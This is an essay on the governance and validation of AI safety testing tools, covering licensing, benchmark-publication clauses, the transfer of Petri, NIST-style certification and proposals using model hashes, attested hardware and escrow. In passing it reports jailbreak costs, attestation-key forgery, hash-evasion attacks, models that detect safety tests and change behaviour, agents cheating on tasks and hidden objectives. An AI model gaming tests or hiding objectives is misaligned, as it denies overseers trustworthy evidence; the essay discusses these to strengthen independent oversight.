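Microsoft charges nothing for PhotoDNA, but it decides who may use the program and has not published the code. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed it in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. The program converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes in each part. The result is a list of 144 numbers that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. A website can compare these numbers with those of known illegal images without storing the illegal images.

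Restricting access to PhotoDNA has a good purpose, because an offender who could run it freely could keep altering a picture until it no longer matched. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, did this to several openly available programs of the same type and got more than 99 per cent of the altered images past them. Their method needed only the programs' output, so limiting who can run a program protects against this attack, but keeping its design secret adds little.

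Secrecy about the design also made it harder for independent experts to check Microsoft's claim that nobody could turn the numbers back into a picture. In 2021, after outsiders had got hold of a working copy, the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network that did so, producing blurry but often recognisable thumbnails. By then, companies had been using the numbers for more than a decade, believing that they revealed nothing. Experts with access to the design might have found the problem much earlier.

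Approved outsiders can still use PhotoDNA to check AI systems. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used it, along with other methods, to search LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. The search found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, and child-protection organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the nonprofit behind the collection, withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. Gated access was enough for an independent check in this case. But Microsoft, which controls access to PhotoDNA, now makes its own image generators, so an independent body would be a better gatekeeper.

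Facebook published the code of a similar program, PDQ, in 2019, which gave companies an alternative to Microsoft's. Companies still needed the numbers for known illegal images, which child-protection organisations share only with partners they have approved.

### What an open licence leaves with the owner

In 2005, Nessus was one of the most popular programs for finding security weaknesses in computer networks, and its code was available under the GPL. Tenable, a company co-founded by the program's creator, then made version 3 closed source, which it could do because it owned the main part of the code. Tenable complained that competitors were profiting from Nessus while outsiders contributed almost nothing. Version 2 remained available, and other programmers used it to start OpenVAS, which still exists. But they had to maintain it themselves, under a name that customers didn't know.

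An open licence normally leaves the trademark with the owner. Debian, a version of Linux, distributed the Firefox browser as "Iceweasel" for about ten years because Mozilla would not let it use the Firefox name on code that Mozilla had not approved. A test's name matters more than a browser's because readers use it to judge which scores they can compare. If a developer bought a test and its name, it could attach the name to an easier version, and users of the original would have to explain why theirs was the real one. A neutral owner could use the same right to require anyone who quotes a score to have run the unaltered test.

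The licence also doesn't cover anything that runs only on the owner's servers, such as some of Promptfoo's tests, and it doesn't fund upkeep. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the assessor METR all use Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Its maintainers still had to appeal for $50,000 in bridge funding on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. An independent programmer with 56 accepted changes to Inspect's software asked donors there for $10,000 to cover another month.

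Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection and accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) reports that since May 8, 2026, people who write new tests have had to host them elsewhere, and the collection only lists them. Both changes save the maintainers work. Anyone may still copy the existing tests, but an outsider who finds a mistake has to either persuade a maintainer to correct it or publish a separate version.

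The table compares what the owner of a tool, or a company that buys it, could do under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Can the owner refuse a rival? | What a new owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Not for released versions | Close later versions |
| Share-alike licence | Not for released versions | Close later versions, if it owns all the copyright |
| Patent grant | Not for the patents it covers | Patent later inventions and charge for them |
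| Field-of-use restriction | Yes, by excluding the rival's line of work | Narrow the permitted uses of later versions |
| FRAND promise | No, but it can ask a high price | Ask for more when a licence expires |
| Patent pool | Not for patents in the pool | Keep new patents out of the pool |
| Free but gated licence | Yes | Change the criteria or stop admitting users |

### Contracts that forbid publishing results

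Even when a test is open, the maker of the tested product can forbid users from publishing their results. Database companies have done this since the 1980s. David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compared several databases and found Oracle's unusually slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, phoned his department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university did not. Oracle then changed its licence to stop customers from publishing benchmarks without its approval, and nearly every other database company did the same, according to SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*, though IBM did not.

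Such terms are now called DeWitt clauses. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) quotes in full Microsoft's version for its SQL Server database, which begins "You may not disclose the results of any benchmark test" and allows disclosure only with the company's written approval. *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* (Luu) reports that similar terms have spread to compilers and cloud services.

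The harm is hard to measure because it consists of unpublished results. According to Databricks (2021), researchers often leave out the names of the products they compare, so readers can't tell which database is slow. Cube points out that others don't run tests whose results they can't publish.

Vendors reasonably defend the DeWitt clause by arguing that a tester can make a product look slow by setting it up badly, and few readers could tell. But requiring the vendor's approval is a poor remedy, since a vendor has no reason to object to a mistake that flatters its product. By 2020, Amazon's cloud division had a better rule, which lets people publish benchmarks of its services if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test and allow Amazon to test their products in return. Databricks adopted a similar rule in 2021 when it dropped its own DeWitt clause, so a competitor that benchmarks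 Databricks can't use such a clause to stop Databricks from doing the same. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* explains that the database company PlanetScale has dropped its clause too. Oracle still has one, and the reciprocal rules affect it only if it wants to publish a comparison itself.

Courts have occasionally intervened against DeWitt clauses. In 2003, a New York court ordered the software company Network Associates to stop telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews or benchmark results. The company had cited this term when it demanded that a magazine retract a critical review. The ruling depended on the term's misleading wording, so it did not outlaw such clauses in general.

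AI developers' terms can discourage testing even if they don't mention benchmarks. Tan and colleagues' examples are OpenAI's ban on using its models' outputs to develop competing models and Anthropic's limits on how others may use Claude Code. Making a testing tool open doesn't remove these restrictions, because they are in the contract for the model.

### NSS Labs against the security industry

NSS Labs, a Texas company, tested security software and published ratings. In 2016, the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike later ended the arrangement because it doubted the quality of the tests, which had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then got Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public test, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*. In February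 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to block the report. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published it with a "caution" rating for Falcon, TechTarget reported.

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued the security companies CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), under competition law. According to Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*, it accused them of organising a boycott and complained that the companies used their licences to restrict independent comparative tests. NSS Labs also objected to AMTSO's voluntary testing standard, claiming that the companies were using it to avoid testers they didn't like. AMTSO's members include both testers and the companies whose products they test, and the law firm Schwabe notes that the companies outnumber the testers.

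In 2019, NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike, retracted the Falcon results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. TechTarget reported that the judge dismissed the competition claims in August, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged boycott damaged the market. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October but dropped it on December 3. NSS Labs (2019) stressed that it had dropped the complaint "without prejudice", so it could sue again. AMTSO then asked the court to make NSS Labs pay its legal costs, according to Law360. NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

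No court decided whether there had been a boycott. CrowdStrike was right about at least some of the faults in the Falcon test, which shows that independent testers also make mistakes. But the results stood for about two years and were then withdrawn in a settlement, leaving the public little way to judge what had gone wrong. If NSS Labs had published its settings and shared its samples with other laboratories, CrowdStrike could have pointed to particular errors and others could have checked them. The lawsuit also lasted more than 14 months without reaching a trial, so small testers would be better off getting a written right to publish before they start testing.

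### Petri's new owner

Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026, saying this would help people see Petri's results as neutral and credible. Petri's code was already free, but the handover changed who decides which scenarios the next version includes, how the judge scores them and what licence applies. Anthropic had been making those decisions while selling some of the models that Petri compares. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, points out that Anthropic gave up direct control over a tool it uses to assess its own models.

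Meridian's founder, J.J. Allaire, created Inspect. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) describes leading that work as an engineer at the UK AI Security Institute, which still develops Inspect with Meridian. Meridian Labs also works on Petri with the institute's red team, so Petri's current maintainers seem to have closer working ties to a government that tests models than to any company that sells them. This is an improvement, but much of the public testing software now depends on one nonprofit and one government office.

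Anthropic's announcement does not identify Meridian's funders, its board members, or who would settle a dispute about a scenario that made Claude look bad, so it is hard to say how independent Meridian is. A nonprofit that got half its budget from one developer would struggle to release a test that embarrassed that developer, even if its rules allowed it. Nonprofit status is not a permanent safeguard either. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a for-profit company now runs its business.

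Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may not look neutral to everyone. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI risk. Such ties don't show that a test is wrong, but they are a reason for an organisation like Meridian to publish its funding and decisions, so that critics can examine those instead of guessing at its motives.

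Petri still depends on developers' models. In the sample commands in Meridian's documentation, one Claude model questions an OpenAI model and another Claude model grades the answers. Users can choose different models, but anyone who copies the example is using Anthropic's products to judge a competitor's. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* rates evaluation projects' independence on a scale from none to high, and calls it "partial" when a team controls the design and publication of its tests but relies on infrastructure that others can withdraw. Petri would fit that description when it runs on hosted models, because their owners can block an account. Using downloadable models for the questioning and grading would remove much of this dependence, though the results might be worse.

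The transfer therefore protected against one danger, that Anthropic might bias or close later versions of Petri. It did not affect the private audit behind Anthropic's main claims about Claude, or give outsiders any new access to models.

Anthropic compared the handover to its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced that MCP would go to a new Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, and competing products such as ChatGPT and Gemini supported it. MCP's maintainers kept making the technical decisions.

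Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 to join the fund's top tier. According to The Stack, this gives them influence over its strategy, budget and approval of new projects. The fund later added 97 members and chose David Nalley of Amazon Web Services to chair its governing board.

This arrangement suits a connection standard because the members, though they compete, all want their products to work together, and each can stop the others from taking over. It would suit a safety test much less well, because all the large developers benefit if the test is easy to pass. AMTSO had a similar problem, as more of its members made products than tested them. A neutral steward for an assurance tool needs to be independent of the tested companies as a group, so those companies should not hold most of the votes or provide most of the money.

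### Selling a tool without closing it

Suppose five people have built a program that lets outsiders check whether a developer's published safety scores match its original test records. Part of it runs on their servers, and several developers use it. One of these developers offers $20 million for the company. Of that, $6 million is for the team's help over the next three years, $4 million is for use of the hosted service, $3 million is for the code, and $7 million is for keeping all of this from competitors.

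The team could keep the tool public by making a different deal with these terms:

1. **Irrevocable licence.** Before the sale, the team publishes all its current code under Apache 2.0, which is explicitly irrevocable and covers the team's patents. This costs the team the $3 million for the code, which the buyer can now download, and much of the payment for exclusivity. A rival could also use the code to start a competing service.
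2. **Non-exclusive sale.** The buyer gets the team's help and permanent use of the hosted software, but the company stays independent and can offer other customers the same terms. The team loses the rest of the $7 million and has to keep running a business.
3. **Code escrow.** An independent agent holds an up-to-date copy of the hosted software and its installation instructions. If the service closes or stops working for 30 days, the agent gives the copy to a neutral steward, which may run and publish it. The team pays the agent's fees, perhaps several thousand dollars a year. It also has to spend time checking that a stranger could rebuild the service from the copy, since the copy may otherwise be useless.
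4. **Steward's veto.** A nonprofit that takes no money from tested developers owns the tool's name and must approve any sale of the company, change of licence or closure of the service. This makes the company worth less to future buyers. The steward might also block a sale that would have rescued the company, so the contract should set a deadline for its decision and list the grounds for refusal.
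5. **Publication rights.** Any user may publish any result without approval from the company or the buyer, after a delay of up to 30 days if the result would reveal an unrepaired security flaw. The buyer may pay less because it can't suppress bad news about its own models. The team also can't stop users from publishing evidence that the tool is faulty.

Under these terms, the buyer would pay about $10 million instead of $20 million. If four other developers each paid $1.5 million for similar help and use of the service, the team would recover $6 million of the difference and be $4 million short, before counting the extra work and running costs. A charity or government that wanted to keep the tool public could offer to cover the shortfall, which would cost much less than outbidding the developer for the whole company.

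The team has to publish the code and transfer the name before the sale, because afterwards those decisions may belong to the buyer. The steward has to sign the contract too. If the buyer made its promises only to the company, then after the sale it would own the only party that could enforce them. The steward would also need money for lawyers, which the team might have to set aside from the sale. Public promises such as OpenAI's about Promptfoo are easier to obtain, but users would probably struggle to enforce them in court.

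If the buyer insists on owning the whole company, the team has to give up the non-exclusive sale and probably the veto over later sales. The team can still publish the code, give the name to the steward and put the hosted software in escrow. Of these measures, escrow would have helped Neptune's users most, because they depended on servers that the buyer shut down.

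## How a public validator works

Escrow and a steward's veto can keep a testing tool available, but buyers also need to know whether a safety score is true. A public validator is a body or service that checks any applicant's claim against published rules and makes the result public. Nobody yet does all of this for safety claims about the leading AI models. The US government has done it for encryption software since 1995, and its programme shows what such a service can achieve and how it can go wrong.

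### Validating encryption software

A cryptographic module is the part of a program or device that encrypts data, signs messages and manages keys. US federal agencies that rely on encryption generally have to use modules with a certificate from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the certification programme with the Canadian government.

To get a certificate, a company first has to show that its algorithms give correct results. For example, a hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. To test one, as NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* explains, the company tells a NIST server which message lengths its program can handle. The server generates suitable test messages, the program computes their fingerprints, and the server checks the results. NIST never receives the program. Anyone can practise on a free demonstration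 server and download NIST's *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators*, the code that generates and checks the tests. But only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a public listing, which names the vendor, the program, the system it ran on and the date.

A laboratory then examines the whole module against a published standard, FIPS 140-3, which covers, for example, how the module erases keys and checks itself when it starts. Government reviewers read the laboratory's report and, if satisfied, publish a certificate. They have validated more than 5,000 modules since the programme began, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016). The company pays the laboratory, which pays NIST a fee towards the review. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the total can easily exceed $200,000 per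 module.

Under this system, a company can't grade its own work, and a competitor can't block it from being validated, because the rules are public and any accredited laboratory can do the testing. The algorithm tests work so well because a hash function has exactly one correct output for each message, which the server can calculate, whereas nobody can calculate the right reply to a user who is close to a manic episode.

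### Delays and false comfort

The programme is slow. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In April 2025, OpenSSL added methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, but its validated module didn't get a certificate until about 19 months later, in November 2026. By December, 23 of the 854 records under the current standard covered either of the two main new methods. Hurst could count them because the records are public. An earlier post, Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, describes how Hurst combined the records into a searchable dataset.

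NIST acknowledges in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, that reviewers have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. The average government review took 367 days under the previous standard and 542 under the current one, according to programme figures cited in *What happens on September 21, 2026* by SafeLogic, which sells encryption modules. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for a testing laboratory, put the whole programme at about 15 people, with 236 modules in the queue.

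The programme began allowing provisional validations in February 2024 to shorten the queue, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. By then, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, two years after reviewers began accepting modules for it. The queue has shrunk more recently, from 244 modules in July 2026 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 182 on November 24 (NIST's *Modules In Process List*). NIST's *IUT List* names the modules still with laboratories, so customers can at least see who is waiting.

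These delays leave customers with poor choices. All certificates under the old standard became "historical" in September 2026. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, told providers whose new module was still in the queue that they could adopt it early or keep the old one, but had to record either choice as a risk.

AI models change too quickly for a process like this. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 before the end of the year, so a certificate that took 19 months would describe a model that few people still used.

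A certificate can also give false comfort. It applies to one version of a module in one configuration, and does not cover the product around it or the people who run it. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists serious flaws in validated modules. In one, known as ROCA, an Infineon software library generated keys that were far too easy for attackers to work out. In some YubiKeys, small devices for logging in securely, the self-tests that the standard required introduced a flaw, so the certified model was weaker than the ordinary one. The article also cites a sales engineer's claim that over 90 per cent of one vendor's customers who buy certified devices run them with the certified mode switched off. This is only an anecdote, but a certificate does not prevent customers from switching that mode off.

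The article still recommends validation as a minimum for buyers, because the programme drove a generation of worthless encryption products off the market. This seems right, because a certificate that shows only that the basic calculations are correct is useful as long as nobody takes it as proof of anything more.

### What exists for AI

Government institutes have the most expertise. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test leading models at public expense, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. But an institute can test only what the developer provides in time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the British institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so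 the public had no independent confirmation of the fix.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the abilities of leading models and is not releasing it. Such evaluations can delay a product. The US government asked OpenAI for the early limits on GPT-5.6 to allow time for assessments, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). There may be good security reasons to hide the test questions, but outsiders can't judge whether the government treats companies equally if they can't read the rules.

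Singapore's government launched AI Verify, which has public rules, in 2022 and made the software open source a year later. It turns broad principles such as fairness into tests and questionnaires, with no pass mark. Companies usually complete these themselves, which makes the resulting report a self-assessment, but outside testers can also use the software. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven laws and policy frameworks and found that AI Verify came closest to matching its claims to the available evidence. Its tests can support claims about bias or robustness, but can't show that a model has no hidden objective.

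MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its speed tests of AI hardware, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. The first version covered 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons gives developers practice prompts, keeps the official ones hidden and grades each system on a five-point scale. A system earned the top grade if it gave unsafe replies to fewer than 0.1 per cent of prompts.

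Several organisations also publish running comparisons of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks with private questions and reports on 78 model releases. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, measures how much an attacker must spend to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes another tracker, which scores model families on both ability and safety.

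| Validator | What it checks | Who runs the test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Government staff | British taxpayers |
| AI Verify | Fairness, robustness and management practices | Usually the company itself | Singapore's government and member companies |
| AILuminate | Unsafe replies from chatbots | MLCommons | Member companies, including AI developers |
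| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Misuse, safeguards and the conduct of agents | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, which also sells AI security products |
| Safety Index | Refusal of harmful requests | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, which also sells data on AI models |

Most of these arrangements have commercial ties. Artificial Analysis drew up its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models. Gray Swan lists results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron called "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that it sometimes ranks a model it has worked on. Nonprofits have a milder form of the same problem. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations.

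Applicants also pay to have their encryption validated, but the laboratories need accreditation and government reviewers read their reports. AI evaluators have no equivalent supervisor, though the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires members who follow it to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Developers have not filled the gap by inviting auditors in, either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies instead of models, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits.

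Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest may be unable to show that it tested the model the public uses, or that the published results include every run.

### A fingerprint for every model

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, set up the country's AI Evaluation Center in 2023. In 2026, Tang proposed a way for outsiders to check a developer's safety tests without getting the model. The developer would publish a hash of each deployed model, record its tests in attested hardware, and put a copy of the model in escrow for later release. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could stand in for some of the missing evidence.

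The hash would become part of the model's name. SHA-256, a standard hashing method, reduces any file to 64 characters, and changing one number in the model changes the whole hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Developers can now alter a model and keep its name, so a test from last month may describe a model that users can no longer get.

Tang compares this to reproducible builds in software, where anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file and can confirm it by comparing hashes. The comparison explains the idea well, although these builds are much more common in open-source software than in proprietary operating systems, where Tang describes them as normal.

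Computing the hash of a very large model takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Deciding what to include in the hash is harder. A hash of the weights alone would leave out the system prompt, the safety filters and other settings, and the filters on Fable 5 changed its score on one science test by nearly 40 percentage points. If the hash covers everything, it will change with every small repair, and the old test results will no longer strictly apply. A validator would need rules about which changes require a new test, or developers might put off repairs to keep their certificates.

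A hash also proves little by itself when the model runs on the developer's computers. Users see only the replies, so a dishonest company could publish one model's hash while running another. Someone has to check that the replies come from the model that was hashed, either with attested hardware or by running the model again.

### Whether a second run gives the same answer

Running a saved prompt again is a useful check only if the same model always gives the same reply. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random. A developer can turn this off, but the replies may still vary because of how computers round numbers.

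If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling at once. A tiny difference may change which of two closely matched words the model picks, and two replies to the same prompt then differ from that word on.

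In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines turned off random choice in an open model with 235 billion parameters, sent it the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different replies. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the number of other requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from the normal 26 seconds to 42.

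So identical outputs are possible, but usually only with the same software on the same type of chip. A developer might offer this slower mode only for tests, but then the tested set-up would differ slightly from the one customers use. Tests of AI agents are harder to repeat because the agent may search the web or use other programs. The validator would have to save everything the agent received and feed it back in the same order.

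### Test records in attested hardware

Tang's next step is to run the tests for a model's system card inside a trusted execution environment, such as the one Intel's TDX provides. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what is inside. The hardware would sign a record of the model's hash, the hashes of the inputs and the complete transcripts. The developer could keep sensitive transcripts private and publish only their hashes, which would stop it from rewriting them later.

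The test log has to be complete as well as unaltered. If a developer ran 1,000 tests and deleted the 20 worst results, each of the remaining 980 records would still be genuine. A simple remedy is for each record to include the hash of the previous one. Removing a record from the middle then breaks the chain, and publishing the final hash prevents anyone from removing records from the end without being detected.

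This still would not reveal tests that the developer ran on other machines. The developer could test several versions of the model in private and officially record only the one that did best. The validator can limit this by withholding the official questions until the recorded run begins.

Protected hardware adds fairly little computing time. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 chip, the protected mode slowed typical requests to language models by less than 7 per cent. The largest models need many chips, however, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

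Security is the bigger worry. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations. They could then forge the evidence, including evidence that appeared to come from protected Nvidia chips. The developer owns the servers, so it would have the physical access needed to forge a record, and it also has the most reason to do so. Public validation would be safer on machines in a neutral building, much as in the proposals for treaty verification.

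### Escrow and zero-knowledge proofs

Under Tang's plan, an independent escrow agent would also hold a copy of the deployed system with the same hash. The developer would commit in advance to the conditions for releasing it. Tang gives the example of releasing it once public models surpass it on every risk that evaluators track. After the release, anyone could compute the hash, repeat the tests and compare the transcripts.

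Storing a terabyte in the cloud costs about $25 a month, but protecting it costs much more. An agent that held several companies' leading models would be an obvious target for thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. Splitting the decryption key among several organisations would help, since a thief would have to steal from more than one of them.

The release may come years after the tests, too late to prevent any harm from the model. Its main value is that a developer has less reason to falsify a record if it expects people to check it eventually. But somebody has to decide when the conditions for release are met, and a model that is harmless on every tracked risk may be dangerous in a way nobody thought to track. Developers will also resist giving away their most valuable property. In a milder version, the escrow agent would repeat the tests privately and publish only whether the results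 matched. This would bring most of the benefit much sooner, without releasing the model.

Until the release, a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model with the published hash produced a particular reply, without revealing the model. The developer's computer translates every step of the calculation into equations and generates a short proof that the equations hold. Outsiders can check the proof quickly and, unlike with an attestation, don't have to trust a chip maker.

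Making the proof is slow. In 2024, the University of Waterloo's zkLLM system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. At that speed, proving 1,000 test replies would take more than ten days, and the leading models are many times larger. Newer methods and more processors can shorten this, but proving every reply from a leading model remains impractical, so a validator could reasonably ask for proofs of a random sample. The proof also requires whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model first, and the converted version may occasionally reply differently.

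### How much a clean result proves

A validator also has to decide how many tests to run. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent tests all find no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. For large *n*, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

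| Clean tests in a row | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. If people used the model a million times a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. That rate may be acceptable for rude replies but not for instructions on making a weapon.

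The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which repeated runs of the same question are not. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 downloadable models working as agents. The worst model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2 per cent of runs. If each run had been independent and had that same chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once with about 95 per cent of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3 per cent, because the model refused some requests every time and complied with others repeatedly.

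Repeating each request is still worthwhile. On average, the 15 models complied in about 15 per cent of runs, but complied at least once with 28.8 per cent of the requests. A validator that tried each request only once would have missed nearly half of that 28.8 per cent.

A small set of scenarios can separate good models from bad ones, but it can't show that a failure is very rare. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of whether agents cheat on their tasks, which has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. But in the extreme case where every repeat of a scenario ended the same way, the test would amount to only 25 independent trials, and even a perfect score would be compatible with cheating in about 11 per cent of similar scenarios.

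### How many records to check

A validator can detect tampering by checking a random sample of test records. Suppose a developer has altered 2 per cent of its records, and the validator picks 150 at random and can recognise an altered one. The chance that the sample contains none is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the validator has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 150.

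If the hardware hashed every record when the test ran, a computer can check all of them almost instantly, so there is no need to sample. Sampling is useful for slower checks, such as running a prompt again, generating a zero-knowledge proof or asking an expert whether the grade was fair. At 15 minutes per proof, a sample of 150 records would take about a day and a half, compared with ten days for the full set.

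The developer must commit to the full set of records before the validator makes its random choice. Otherwise, the developer could undo its changes to the chosen records. A random sample is also likely to miss a small number of important changes. If a developer altered five of 2,000 records, a random check of 150 would have a 32 per cent chance of finding at least one. Five altered records may be enough to hide every case in which a model helped with a serious crime, so a validator should check all the records in the most dangerous categories and sample the rest.

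### What no validator can fix

A validator can confirm that a company ran a test correctly even when the test measures the wrong thing. This happened in encryption with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006. In 2013, leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency had designed the method with a secret weakness, and NIST withdrew its approval the following year. Companies had implemented the method correctly and received valid certificates for it. The fault was in the standard, so a more careful laboratory would not have helped. Outside cryptographers could point out the possible weakness in 2007 because NIST had published the method.

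AI tests are easier to get wrong because experts disagree about what safe behaviour looks like. 凤凰网 reported that in 29.5 per cent of cases in Arena's test, models had taken some action before refusing. A test that scored only the final reply would have counted those cases as successes. Scores can also mislead people who use them for a different purpose. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services but runs downloadable models without safety filters, because an attacker could remove the filters. This makes sense for comparing what attackers can do, but a hospital that adds its own filters to a downloadable model may get a much safer system than the score suggests.

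A model that behaves differently when it is being tested is even harder to deal with. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in a much simpler way. Their software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted, so regulators' measurements were accurate but didn't reflect normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road.

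An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone programming it to do so. OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to *AI safety* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a validator can learn almost nothing about its behaviour elsewhere from 300,000 clean results. The 3/*n* formula applies only to situations that the model treats the same way as the test.

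Seth and Sankarapu distinguish the claims that behavioural tests can support from those they can't. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough. They can also put bounds on bias or on errors in a well-defined task. They can't establish that a model has no hidden objective or never deceives, since the model could hide either throughout the test. A certificate should therefore name the behaviour and conditions that the validator tested, not simply call the model "safe".

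Validators can study real use, as the Volkswagen researchers did, for example by checking a random sample of conversations with users' permission. They can also examine the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind game in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with tools for this did much better than a team without access to the model's data. A validator could run such tools in attested hardware without the developer having to hand over the weights. But researchers would first have to show that the tools still work on a model that has learned to hide its objectives from them, which no laboratory can yet certify.

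## What outside assessors can see and publish

Anyone can download Petri, but a public tool examines only a model's replies. In November 2026, Apollo Research began assessing four claims about OpenAI's models, which are quoted in full in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first is that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers, and checking this requires training records. The second is that strong tests cannot provoke such behaviour, which an outsider with a public tool and a paid account could test on a released model. The third is that models have not tried it during use inside the company, and checking this requires logs of internal use. The fourth is that any reasoning behind it would be detectable, and checking this requires the model's private reasoning.

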